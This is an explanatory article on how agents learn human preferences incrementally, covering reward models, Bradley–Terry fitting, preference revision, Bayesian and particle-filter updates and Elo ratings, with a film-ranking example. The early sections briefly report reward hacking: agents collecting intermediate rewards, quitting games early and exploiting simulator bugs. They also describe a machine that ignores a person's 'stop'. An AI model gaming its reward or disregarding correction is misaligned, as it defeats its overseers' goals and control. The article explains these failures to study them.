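# Learning human preferences step by step and revising the model as new answers arrive

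## Why an agent has to learn preferences in stages

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence and statistics that studies how to infer what people value from what they say and do. Film recommenders, household robots and chatbots all need some version of it. Computer scientists call such systems agents, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. An agent that acts on someone's behalf needs a model of what that person wants, and it has to build the model from small pieces of evidence. Each piece is typically a comparison, a single answer that the person prefers one option to another, written a ≻ b. Any one comparison leaves most of the person's preferences unknown, and a new one occasionally contradicts the existing model.

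### What a written objective leaves out

In the older approach, a designer writes down the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, without learning anyone's preferences. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model of AI. A route-finding program, for example, is given a number for each stretch of road, such as its length or travel time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens after each action. The agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

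This works well for chess and navigation, where a designer can say exactly what counts as success, but it is harder in everyday life. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave the example of a self-driving car. Most people would say that it should avoid collisions, but a car designed only to do that drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped, as programmed, for a moving object such as a plastic bag in the wind. Programmers can add a rule for plastic bags, but not for things that nobody has thought of yet.

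*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a more technical cause of the same problem. Success is often rare, so an agent rewarded only for success has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps that usually lead towards the goal. Those steps have no value in themselves, and the agent may collect the small rewards without reaching the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey cites agents that pursued intermediate rewards and ignored the task, agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and agents that exploited bugs in a simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that these are mostly toy settings, but argue that the same fault in a care robot could injure someone.

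The best-known case outside the laboratory is weaker evidence. Quanta Magazine reported that YouTube's recommender, which aimed to maximise viewing time, had offered one researcher increasingly extreme videos after she watched footage of campaign rallies. One viewer's experience cannot establish how often this happened, but it illustrates the worry that viewing time is easy to measure and only loosely related to what viewers would say they want.

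### Russell's case for starting out uncertain

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed three principles for designing AI. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast in 2020, summarised them as follows: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

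The argument depends mostly on the second principle, which Russell told 80,000 Hours was hardly a principle at all, "just a statement of fact". If designers cannot write down everything people care about, any objective they install is probably wrong somewhere. A machine that treats that objective as certain will carry on with its highest-scoring plan when a person shouts "stop", because the shout does not change the objective. If it instead treats the objective as a guess, it can count the shout as evidence that the guess was bad. Russell and his colleagues developed this idea formally in assistance games, in which a machine and a person work towards a payoff that only the person knows.

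Uncertainty about a user's preferences helps an agent only if the agent can still learn more and change its choice. A recommender might estimate a 60 per cent chance that the user prefers film A tonight and a 40 per cent chance that the user prefers film B, where the right choice is worth the same either way. If it cannot get more evidence before choosing, it should play A, just as it would if it were sure of A. If it can ask first and the user answers truthfully, it plays the right film every time instead of six times in ten. Russell's proposal therefore leads directly to the question of how a model should change as answers come in.

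The usual way to make this precise is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each candidate account of what the person wants. It then observes the person and updates those probabilities to form the posterior. Russell illustrated this for 80,000 Hours with someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An observer concludes that the person wanted cash. If the person then steps back and repeats the process, the observer may suspect an attempt to get round the withdrawal limit. Once a camera comes into view, the best explanation is that the person is acting in a film.

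The same example shows a difficulty with the third principle. The button-pressing fits all of those explanations, so behaviour is evidence about preferences only if the agent assumes something about how preferences produce behaviour. This assumption is called a response model, and it has to allow for mistakes. The most common one for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of choosing an option depend on how much better it scores than its rival. Russell conceded to Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that the underlying preferences could be very hard to reconstruct, and that preferences also change, sometimes just with a person's mood. In the same article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, credited Russell's group with clarifying what a well-behaved machine would do. Russell's argument seems to make a strong case against certainty,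 but it leaves open how an agent should get from a person's error-prone answers to a usable model.

### Why the evidence comes in pieces

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, a paper for the 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Haret and Wallner connect Russell's problem to the logic of changing one's mind. They write that an artificial agent that deals with people has to learn their preferences, and since it cannot do so instantaneously, it must presumably learn in "intermediate steps, revising along the way". They state this in one sentence before turning to the mathematics, but the claim can be further supported with some counting.

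A preference ordering ranks options from best to worst, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Three films allow six complete orderings, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. A hundred films form 4,950 pairs, which is too many to ask a person about. The agent doesn't need to ask about every pair, because it can usually assume transitivity: if a person prefers a to b and b to c, they prefer a to c. Two answers can therefore settle three pairs. Even so, no question about two films is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orderings, so finding a complete ranking of a hundred films can take at least 525 answers, even if every question is well chosen and every answer is correct.

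Three films, a, b and c, are enough to show what an agent can learn from a single answer. Suppose the agent begins with all six orderings equally probable, learns that a ≻ b, and trusts the answer completely. Three orderings remain, a-b-c, a-c-b and c-a-b, each with a posterior probability of one third. The answer also changes the probability of a ≻ c, a pair the question didn't cover, from one half to two thirds, because a beats c in two of the three remaining orderings. Whether b beats c is still unsettled, though c is now more likely to win. Evidence that settles some of a person's preferences and leaves the rest open is called partial feedback, and practically all evidence about preferences is of this kind.

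Even a more patient user could not tell an agent all their preferences at the start. New films come out that the old answers don't cover, and a self-driving car encounters a plastic bag for the first time. People are also often unsure of their own preferences until they face a concrete choice. Sadigh made this point about self-driving cars. The passers-by she imagined would leave out braking because they wouldn't think of it when asked what they wanted, not because they were hiding their views.

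A ranked list is unsuitable for many agents because it cannot express how much better one option is than another or cover options that nobody has listed. A utility function addresses the first limit by giving each option a number, higher for options that the person prefers. The scores 3, 2 and 1 for three films give the same ordering as 100, 2 and 1, but the second set describes someone who would mind very much about missing the first film. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern linked orderings to utilities in the 1940s. As Russell summarises their result, any agent whose preferences satisfy transitivity and certain other conditions can be viewed as having a utility function and choosing the actions with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

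A reward model deals with the second limit. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores an agent's behaviour by predicting how much people would prefer it, and it can score behaviour that no person has ever judged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, replaces the hand-written reward function with a reward model. People compare samples of the agent's behaviour, the comparisons train the reward model, and the reward model trains the policy. For a chatbot built on a language model, the policy is the way it chooses its responses. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, engineers can test it by itself, and the agent can keep practising with behaviour that nobody has labelled.

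Kaufmann and colleagues describe the person giving feedback as defining the objective and refining it iteratively, whereas in the older approach a designer fixed it in advance. They also explain why researchers so often ask people to compare attempts at a task rather than demonstrate it. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task well, and an agent that learns by imitation struggles to become better than its teacher. People also don't always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Judging which of two attempts is better takes much less skill, but each judgement provides very little information. An agent therefore needs many of them, and later answers may require it to revise what it learned from earlier ones.

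### A film ranking that breaks

Haret and Wallner introduce the difficulty with the example of a streaming service that has built a profile of a user. In the profile, an arthouse film (a) ranks above a biopic (b), which ranks above a comedy (c), and the service displays the films in that order. Then the user volunteers that they like the comedy better than the arthouse film (c ≻ a).

Adding the new comparison to the profile makes it inconsistent. The profile then contains a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. By transitivity, the first two imply a ≻ c, which contradicts the user's new answer. The three comparisons form a cycle, a set of comparisons that no ordering can satisfy. Of the six possible orderings, three place the arthouse film above the comedy, which contradicts the new answer. The other three, c-a-b, c-b-a and b-c-a, each contradict at least one of the older comparisons.

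A cycle makes the profile useless for ranking films, because whichever film the service puts at the top of the list, the user prefers another one according to the profile. Scores can't represent the cycle either, because the utility of a would have to be higher than that of b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) had already worked through the same cycle with numbered items instead of films. (AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded the modern logic of belief revision.) In that version, someone had asserted that item 1 beats item 2 and that item 2 beats item 3, while the ranking of 1 over 3 was only inferred. Likewise, the film service may have inferred that the user preferred the arthouse film to the comedy without ever being told so, and the new answer contradicts that inference. Dropping the inference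 is not enough, because the two comparisons behind it would immediately produce it again. To keep the new answer, the service has to drop at least one of the older comparisons, and the three comparisons alone don't determine which. Logicians call this kind of change revision, which means accepting a new comparison that contradicts the model while giving up as little of the model as possible.

Two answers can conflict without strictly contradicting each other. Russell gave 80,000 Hours the example of a machine that learns that someone is a vegan and then learns that the same person voted for Donald Trump. He called the two facts contradictory, but both can be true, and the combination is only improbable under a general picture of how people's preferences go together. A machine that stores probabilities can adjust them to fit the new answer, while one that stores a single ranking, like the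 film service, has none to adjust. How much trouble a surprising answer causes therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to store.

That choice is the first of several that the service's designers face. They have to decide whether the profile should be a ranking, a set of scores or a spread of probabilities, and what to infer from a user's answer. They also need rules for updating the profile after each answer, choosing the next question and deciding when to stop asking. When an answer such as c ≻ a conflicts with the profile, they should find out why before changing anything. The user may have clicked on the wrong film, want something light tonight, or have developed a taste for comedies, or the profile may have been wrong from the start. If the answer stands, the designers must choose which older comparison to give up. They must also decide how long old answers should count,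 since a ranking from three years ago may no longer reflect the user's tastes. Developers of language models face the same decisions when they retrain a reward model on new batches of comparisons and when a chatbot has to keep track of one user's wishes within a conversation. Meanwhile, the service still has to recommend a film tonight, so its designers need to decide how far it should act on a profile that tomorrow's answer may overturn.

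## Deciding what to represent and what an answer reveals

The film service's profile of a user might be a ranking, a score based on a few features of each film, or a neural reward model. The choice affects what the service can learn about them, how many answers it needs, and what happens when a user who seemed to like arthouse films picks the comedy.

### Rankings, weighted features and reward models

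A preference ordering assumes the least because it can leave two films unranked, whereas a score always ranks one above the other or ties them. But adding a film to a complete ranking of a hundred can take seven more answers. A cycle like the one in the film profile also makes the ranking unusable until the designers discard an answer.

A utility function built on known features needs fewer answers. The designers pick the features, such as a film's length and how violent it is, and the agent learns a weight for each one. In the simplest version, a film's score is the sum of its weighted features. An answer about two films therefore affects the estimated scores of other films too, including ones not yet released. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, used this method to teach robots from comparisons, with features such as a car's speed and its distance from the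 centre of the lane. If the model allows for errors, it can still learn from contradictory answers by settling on weights that are a compromise between them.

The drawback is that the agent can only learn preferences that the features and the formula can express. In one of Bıyık's studies, people gave each of eight targets a different score, then taught a robot to play a variant of mini-golf with those targets. A weighted sum always reached its maximum near the corners of the area the robot could hit, so the robot explored only the edges. Bıyık also tested a Gaussian process, a statistical model that does not fix the shape of the reward function in advance. After the same 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices significantly better than the weighted sum did, and people rated the resulting robot higher.

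A neural reward model works out its own features from raw material such as text. This usually takes thousands of answers, which have to cover the kind of material the model will be used on. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose instructions. Models trained on the two safety-focused datasets were 74 and 75 per cent accurate, compared with 82 per cent for a model trained on a dataset of the same kind as the test. Another reward model supplied the "correct" answers, so these figures do not directly measure agreement with people. When answers disagree, training reduces the average error over all of them without flagging the contradiction. This makes a reward model robust to an occasional wrong click,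 but it also makes a real conflict easy to miss.

### From preferences to answers

Whatever the agent stores, it needs a response model to connect a user's preferences with their clicks. The simplest response model treats every answer as error-free. A single mistaken answer then permanently rules out the user's true ordering, and if the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no possible ordering remains.

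A fixed error rate avoids this. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, whatever the question. After the answers a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, all six orderings of the three films are still possible. The orderings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b each contradict one answer. The other three each contradict two, so if all six were equally probable at first, each of these is now one-ninth as probable as each of the first three. However, under this model a user is as likely to make a mistake when comparing their favourite film with one they hate as when comparing two films they like about equally.

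The Bradley–Terry model makes mistakes rarer as the gap between the options grows. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two options, the chance that the person chooses a is

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that the person will choose each one 50 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring option 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every film's score doesn't change the predictions. The predictions for some pairs also determine the predictions for others. If a user picks the arthouse film over the biopic 73 per cent of the time, and the biopic over the comedy 73 per cent of the time, the model has to predict that they will pick the arthouse film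 over the comedy 88 per cent of the time.

A program fits the model by searching for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for a neural reward model, in which the loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, and training minimises the average loss. At a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 for an answer that favours the higher-scored option and 1.31 for the opposite answer. If a user gives each answer in the film cycle once, the loss is lowest when all three films have the same score, so the model represents the user's contradictory answers as indifference.

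Researchers often multiply the score difference by a rationality coefficient. At zero, the model predicts random choices, and as the coefficient grows, the predicted choices approach being error-free. Choices alone can't separate this coefficient from the scores, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. A user who picks the comedy 88 per cent of the time may like it much more and click carelessly, or like it slightly more and click carefully. The same choices also fit a negative coefficient with the scores reversed, which would describe someone who tries to watch the films they like least. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to exclude such readings, so a designer has to rule them out by assumption.

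Bradley–Terry also treats errors as random, but many human errors are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among them. If the comedy is usually on the left and a user tends to click the left-hand film, the model will count that habit as a taste for comedy.

### What a comparison leaves out

A single click shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the strength of a preference only from how often people choose each option, which takes many answers. Bıyık instead gave people a slider to show how much they preferred one option. In a model based on weighted features, an error-free click rules out the weights on one side of a line. A slider set partway along can narrow the weights to a particular line, which is much more informative if people use the slider consistently.

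A comparison also leaves out the person's reasons. Someone might pick the comedy because it is funny or because it is 90 minutes long, and these reasons lead to different recommendations next time. Without the reasons, a reward model learns to favor whatever the chosen options have in common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the preferred chatbot responses in the data are detailed or polite, training may increase the value of detail and politeness for all requests, including those where they don't matter.

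The data also usually omit the circumstances of the choice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the visual display of options affects which one people prefer. People's preferences can also shift while they label a long series of examples, though training treats their answers as independent. Pooling answers from different people loses more information. If half of a service's users always choose comedies and half always choose arthouse films, the pooled data look the same as if every user had chosen by tossing a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two options cannot identify the types of people in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

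A user who answers "about equal" may like both films the same, see no difference between them, or find them too unlike to compare. Designers lose this distinction whether they count the answer as half a vote for each option or discard it. Many interfaces do not offer the answer at all, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises alignment data in general for this omission. A rational person forced to choose between options they cannot compare may give answers that look like mistakes.

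### When people do not answer as Bradley–Terry assumes

People break the model's assumptions in many ways, so we need to know what the fitted scores mean when the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues start with the true probability that a person chooses one option over another in a given context, without assuming that scores determine it. They prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between these true probabilities and the ones the scores predict, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the person's answers.

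The closest approximation can be poor, and it depends on which questions the service asks. Suppose a user picks the arthouse film over the biopic 80 per cent of the time, the biopic over the comedy 80 per cent of the time, and the comedy over the arthouse film 80 per cent of the time. If the service asks about the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all the films the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, however many answers the user gives. If the service never asks the user to choose between the comedy and the arthouse film, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly, but they predict that the user will choose the arthouse film over the comedy 94 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

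Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on two artificial sets of answers. One set followed Bradley–Terry, and they altered the other so that no scores could reproduce it. They designed both sets to have the same best-fitting scores, and the learned scores approached these in both cases as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. More data can't remove the error that comes from using the wrong response model.

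The researchers also find that the scores are exactly right when each option can be given a positive number such that the odds of one option beating another always equal the ratio of their numbers. This holds, for example, if one process generates the winning responses to a prompt and another independently generates the losing ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the winners to its probability among the losers. A developer who creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks that independence, so Bradley–Terry may not suit the data. The researchers acknowledge that independence is difficult to check in real text.

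### Changing the answers to fit the model

Designers who find a mismatch can look for a better response model or try to get people to answer as the existing one assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. Most work on such clips assumes that people compare partial return, the total reward collected during each clip. An alternative is that people compare regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

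The researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid. Players lost one point for each ordinary move, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Because everyone had learned the same point values, the researchers could check what an algorithm inferred from the answers against those values.

The first experiment showed people each clip's return or regret next to the clip, with about 40 people in each group. In both cases, answers moved significantly towards the intended model, and algorithms that learned from them generally found near-optimal behaviour more often. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating return or regret requires already knowing the reward function.

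The method in the second experiment could work in practice. The researchers trained groups of ten people to calculate return or regret and choose accordingly, then removed the numbers. Both groups' choices again moved significantly towards the model they had been taught. Compared with an untrained control group, the regret group's answers led to better learned reward functions, but the return group's answers led to worse ones. The researchers conclude that all the training improved the reward functions, but the return group's results contradict this.

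A method like this is most useful if people can learn it in one task and apply it in another where nobody knows the reward function. The researchers therefore trained people on the delivery game and then had them compare clips from a spaceship game with different point values. The people trained on partial return applied the method to the new game, but the answers of those trained on regret fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. The regret group also found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, so the researchers suspect fatigue. But the control group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Reward functions learned from the regret group's answers still produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's, though the researchers judged this from graphs,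 without a statistical test.

Rewording the question was the method that took the least effort, and it had the smallest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move answers towards regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third response model significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

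These are small studies of a simple game. The rewording experiment had nine people in each group, after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 for poor understanding or inattention. The idea itself also has a problem, because people can be trained to follow a rule they don't always agree with. In the second experiment, people trained to choose by partial return rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. Their answers fitted the model better partly because they were following an instruction. This did little harm to the test in the game, because the researchers had supplied the values. A film service that trained its users to answer in a certain way would have no known values to check the answers against, and might collect very consistent answers to a question its users did not care about.

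### Values that may not share a scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's preferences sometimes cannot be turned into scores at all, because some values are incommensurable: people have no common measure for them. Even a perfect response model would not help in such cases. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good.

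A small change to the example shows why this is a problem for a utility function. Suppose the secure country now also offers a slightly better flat. The person clearly prefers the new offer to the original, but still cannot choose between the new offer and staying. If having no preference meant having equal scores, staying would have the same score as both offers. The two offers would then have equal scores even though the person prefers one of them, so no assignment of single numbers represents these preferences.

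A person may have no definite preference to work out. *The Specification Trap* (2025) supports this with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that incommensurability belongs to the values themselves, so further reflection need not remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. They conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation, and that it leaves out the reasons for the trade-offs it contains.

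The best reply is to keep learning preferences but stop scoring options on a single scale. An agent can store several scores for each option, here one for freedom and one for security, and rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The offer with the better flat then ranks above the original offer, but neither is ranked against staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend such representations. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives a theory of how to learn these scores from error-prone comparisons. The critics also concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact, while a bare list of comparisons gives little guidance in a new situation. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing a film is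 probably one such task, since most people are willing to weigh length against reviews.

*The Specification Trap* denies that using several scores solves the problem, and the objection has some merit. An agent with two unranked options still has to act, and if it falls back on fixed weights, it is using a single scale again. But it can also leave the decision to the person, which would be tiresome for choosing films but seems right for deciding whether to emigrate. More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the norms of its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that these norms can be incommensurable too, so aligning with them doesn't avoid the difficulty.

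The same paper argues that preference data can't reveal a person's values in a hard choice, because there is no preference to record. That is true of one forced answer, but a set of answers can show that the model doesn't fit. Suppose that people split evenly between staying and the original offer, and choose the better flat over the original offer 88 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they should also choose the better flat over staying 88 per cent of the time. If they split evenly between those two as well, no single set of scores fits their answers. The designers would know that the model was wrong, but not whether the cause was incommensurable values or something more ordinary, such as people ignoring the flat when so much else was at stake.

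## Updating the model after each answer

The film service needs a rule for updating a user's stored preferences after each answer. Most rules in use are versions of four procedures. The service can discard every candidate that contradicts the answer, change the probability of every candidate, adjust the scores of the two films slightly, or refit all the scores using every answer so far. The film cycle a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a is useful for comparing these procedures because each one produces a different profile from it.

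### Discarding what the answer rules out

The agent starts with every ordering or utility function it considers possible and deletes those that conflict with each new answer. With three films, the answers a ≻ b and b ≻ c leave only the ordering a ≻ b ≻ c.

A utility function with weighted features has infinitely many possible weights, so a program stores limits on the weights instead of listing them. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) gives the rule for a person who makes no mistakes. The program subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's, multiplies each difference by its weight, adds the results, and keeps only the weights for which the total is at least zero. Suppose a user picks a film that scores 2 points higher for humour and 1 point higher for length than the rejected film. The program then keeps the weights for which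 twice the humour weight plus the length weight is at least zero. With two features, only the direction of the pair of weights affects which film the user prefers, so the first answer leaves half a circle of possible directions. A second answer that cuts this arc in the middle leaves a quarter of the circle.

The agent must then pick one set of weights from the region that remains. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this for error-free answers with a linear program, a standard method of finding the best point within a set of straight-line limits. This takes little computation even with thousands of answers, but a single point can match the user's true weights more closely than the answers justify. After one answer, the middle of the half-circle might happen to be exactly the true direction. *ToM-2* therefore measures how well the candidates match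 the truth on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Here the middle direction would score 1, but the average over the half-circle would be 0.64.

If a user makes a mistake in one answer out of ten, the true ordering has a 35 per cent chance of remaining after ten answers and a 12 per cent chance after twenty, and once deleted it is never restored. In the film cycle the problem is obvious because no ordering is left, but a mistake can also go unnoticed. Suppose the user's true ordering is b-a-c, but they click on a by accident when comparing it with b. They then answer b ≻ c and a ≻ c correctly. All three answers fit a-b-c, so only the wrong ordering is left and there is no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

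### Changing the probability of every candidate

Bayesian updating keeps every candidate and changes how probable each one is. The agent multiplies a candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the answer, then divides all the results by their total so that they add up to 1:

P(ordering | answer) = P(answer | ordering) × P(ordering) / P(answer).

Suppose the six orderings start out equally probable and one answer in ten is wrong. An answer then has a probability of 0.9 under each ordering it agrees with and 0.1 under the others. The probabilities of the orderings change as follows.

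| Ordering | Start | After a ≻ b | After b ≻ c | After c ≻ a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | 17% | 30% | 69% | 30% |
| b-c-a | 17% | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| c-a-b | 17% | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| a-c-b | 17% | 30% | 8% | 3% |
| b-a-c | 17% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| c-b-a | 17% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

After two answers, the weight of a-b-c has been multiplied by 0.9 twice, which gives 0.81. Four other orderings disagree with one answer each and have a weight of 0.09 apiece, while c-b-a disagrees with both and has a weight of 0.01. The six weights add up to 1.18, so the probability of a-b-c is 0.81 divided by 1.18, or 69 per cent.

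The agent can also calculate how likely the next answer is. The three orderings that put c above a have a combined probability of 16 per cent. If one of them is true, the user will answer c ≻ a with probability 0.9. If none is, the user will still give that answer by mistake with probability 0.1. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.1, or about 23 per cent, to the answer that contradicted the service's single ranking.

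When c ≻ a arrives, a-b-c falls to 30 per cent, and b-c-a and c-a-b rise to the same level. Each film now has a one-in-three chance of being the user's favourite, but the agent keeps some of what it learned about each pair. It still gives a 63 per cent probability to each preference in the cycle (a over b, b over c and c over a).

The assumed error rate strongly affects how surprising the answer c ≻ a is, but has little effect on the final probabilities. With a 1 per cent error rate, a-b-c reaches 96 per cent after two answers, and the answer c ≻ a then has a probability of only 3 per cent. After that answer, the same three orderings still tie at 33 per cent each.

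A confident but wrong prior causes more trouble. Suppose the service starts with a-b-c at 95 per cent and each other ordering at 1 per cent, while the user's true ordering is c-b-a. The user correctly answers b ≻ a and then c ≻ b. Both answers contradict a-b-c, yet it still leads with 45 per cent, ahead of c-b-a at 38 per cent. With an even prior, c-b-a would have 69 per cent. An ordering with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user answers.

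The response model can be wrong as well. With an assumed error rate of 10 per cent, each answer of a ≻ b multiplies the odds that the user prefers a by nine, so five such answers turn even odds into 59,049 to 1. If the answers came from a habit, such as choosing whichever film is on the left, the agent has counted it as five independent pieces of evidence.

The computation needed for exact updating also grows quickly with the number of films. Each answer requires one multiplication per ordering, which is trivial for three films and manageable for ten, but fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion orderings.

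### Approximating the probabilities with samples

Continuous weights cannot be listed, so programs usually represent the posterior with a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand sets of weights. One way to draw the sample is the Metropolis–Hastings method, which starts with any set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, the program moves to them. If they are half as probable, it moves with a probability of one half and otherwise stays. After many steps, the program has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Each step compares only two candidates, so the program never has to compute the total that Bayes' rule divides by.

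In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used an adaptive version of this method to learn how drivers weigh staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The program drew a new sample after every answer, which is slow because each proposed step must account for all the answers so far.

A particle filter updates the model without starting again. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for optimising designs with several competing objectives, draws its candidates, or particles, once from the prior. After each answer, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability the particle gave to that answer. Eventually a few particles hold nearly all the weight, so the program tracks the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. When this falls below half the number of particles, the program draws a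 new set at random, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. This resampling copies likely candidates several times and tends to remove unlikely ones.

The film example shows what can go wrong. If the six orderings are treated as six particles, the effective sample size is 3.7 after a ≻ b and 2.0 after b ≻ c. The second figure is below three, so the program draws a new set. There is a 37 per cent chance that this set contains neither b-c-a nor c-a-b. If c ≻ a then arrives, the filter will usually keep a-b-c well ahead, although all three orderings should be equally likely. A lost particle, like an ordering that the agent has deleted, does not come back by itself. Designers can use more particles, or shift the copies slightly after each draw so that they cover nearby weights.

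With enough particles, the approximation can be very good. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn one another's values, used synthetic data to compare a particle filter with a much fuller calculation over a fine grid. The two correlated above 0.993 in every case, and the filter was typically several orders of magnitude faster. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also uses a particle filter, because the exact update is hard to calculate directly.

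Another option is to replace the posterior with a bell curve. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights and measures how quickly the fit worsens in each direction around them. In directions where it worsens quickly, the curve is narrow and the agent is fairly sure of the weights. Bıyık used this for his Gaussian process. He notes that expectation propagation is more accurate but slower, since it repeatedly adjusts a separate approximation for each answer.

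Even with the faster method, updating a Gaussian process becomes slow as answers accumulate, because doubling their number multiplies the computing time by about eight. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tests a Gaussian process on a standard optimisation problem. With two variables it completed about 850 comparisons in ten hours, and with ten variables it ran out of memory after 650. The paper's own neural method completed all 4,000 comparisons in the ten-variable version.

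### Moving the scores a little

The cheapest procedure stores one score per option and changes only the two scores involved in the answer. The best-known example is the Elo system, which rates chess players and now also ranks language models. If options a and b have ratings R(a) and R(b), the expected chance of a winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(b) − R(a)) / 400)).

If a wins, its rating rises by K × (1 − E) and b's falls by the same amount. The constant K sets the size of the correction. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does. With K at 32 and all three films starting at 1,500, the film cycle gives these ratings.

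| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500.0 | 1,500.0 | 1,500.0 |
| After a ≻ b | 1,516.0 | 1,484.0 | 1,500.0 |
| After b ≻ c | 1,516.0 | 1,500.7 | 1,483.3 |
| After c ≻ a | 1,498.5 | 1,500.7 | 1,500.8 |

The arthouse film goes from first place to last, 1.5 points below where it started. It gained 16 points for beating the biopic, when the two had equal ratings, but lost 17.5 to the comedy, because by then the arthouse film was the predicted winner.

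Elo assumes the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that each correction is a single step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and that K is the step size. A larger K makes the ratings adapt faster but fluctuate more. The same step works on a neural reward model, except that it changes parameters that all the options share.

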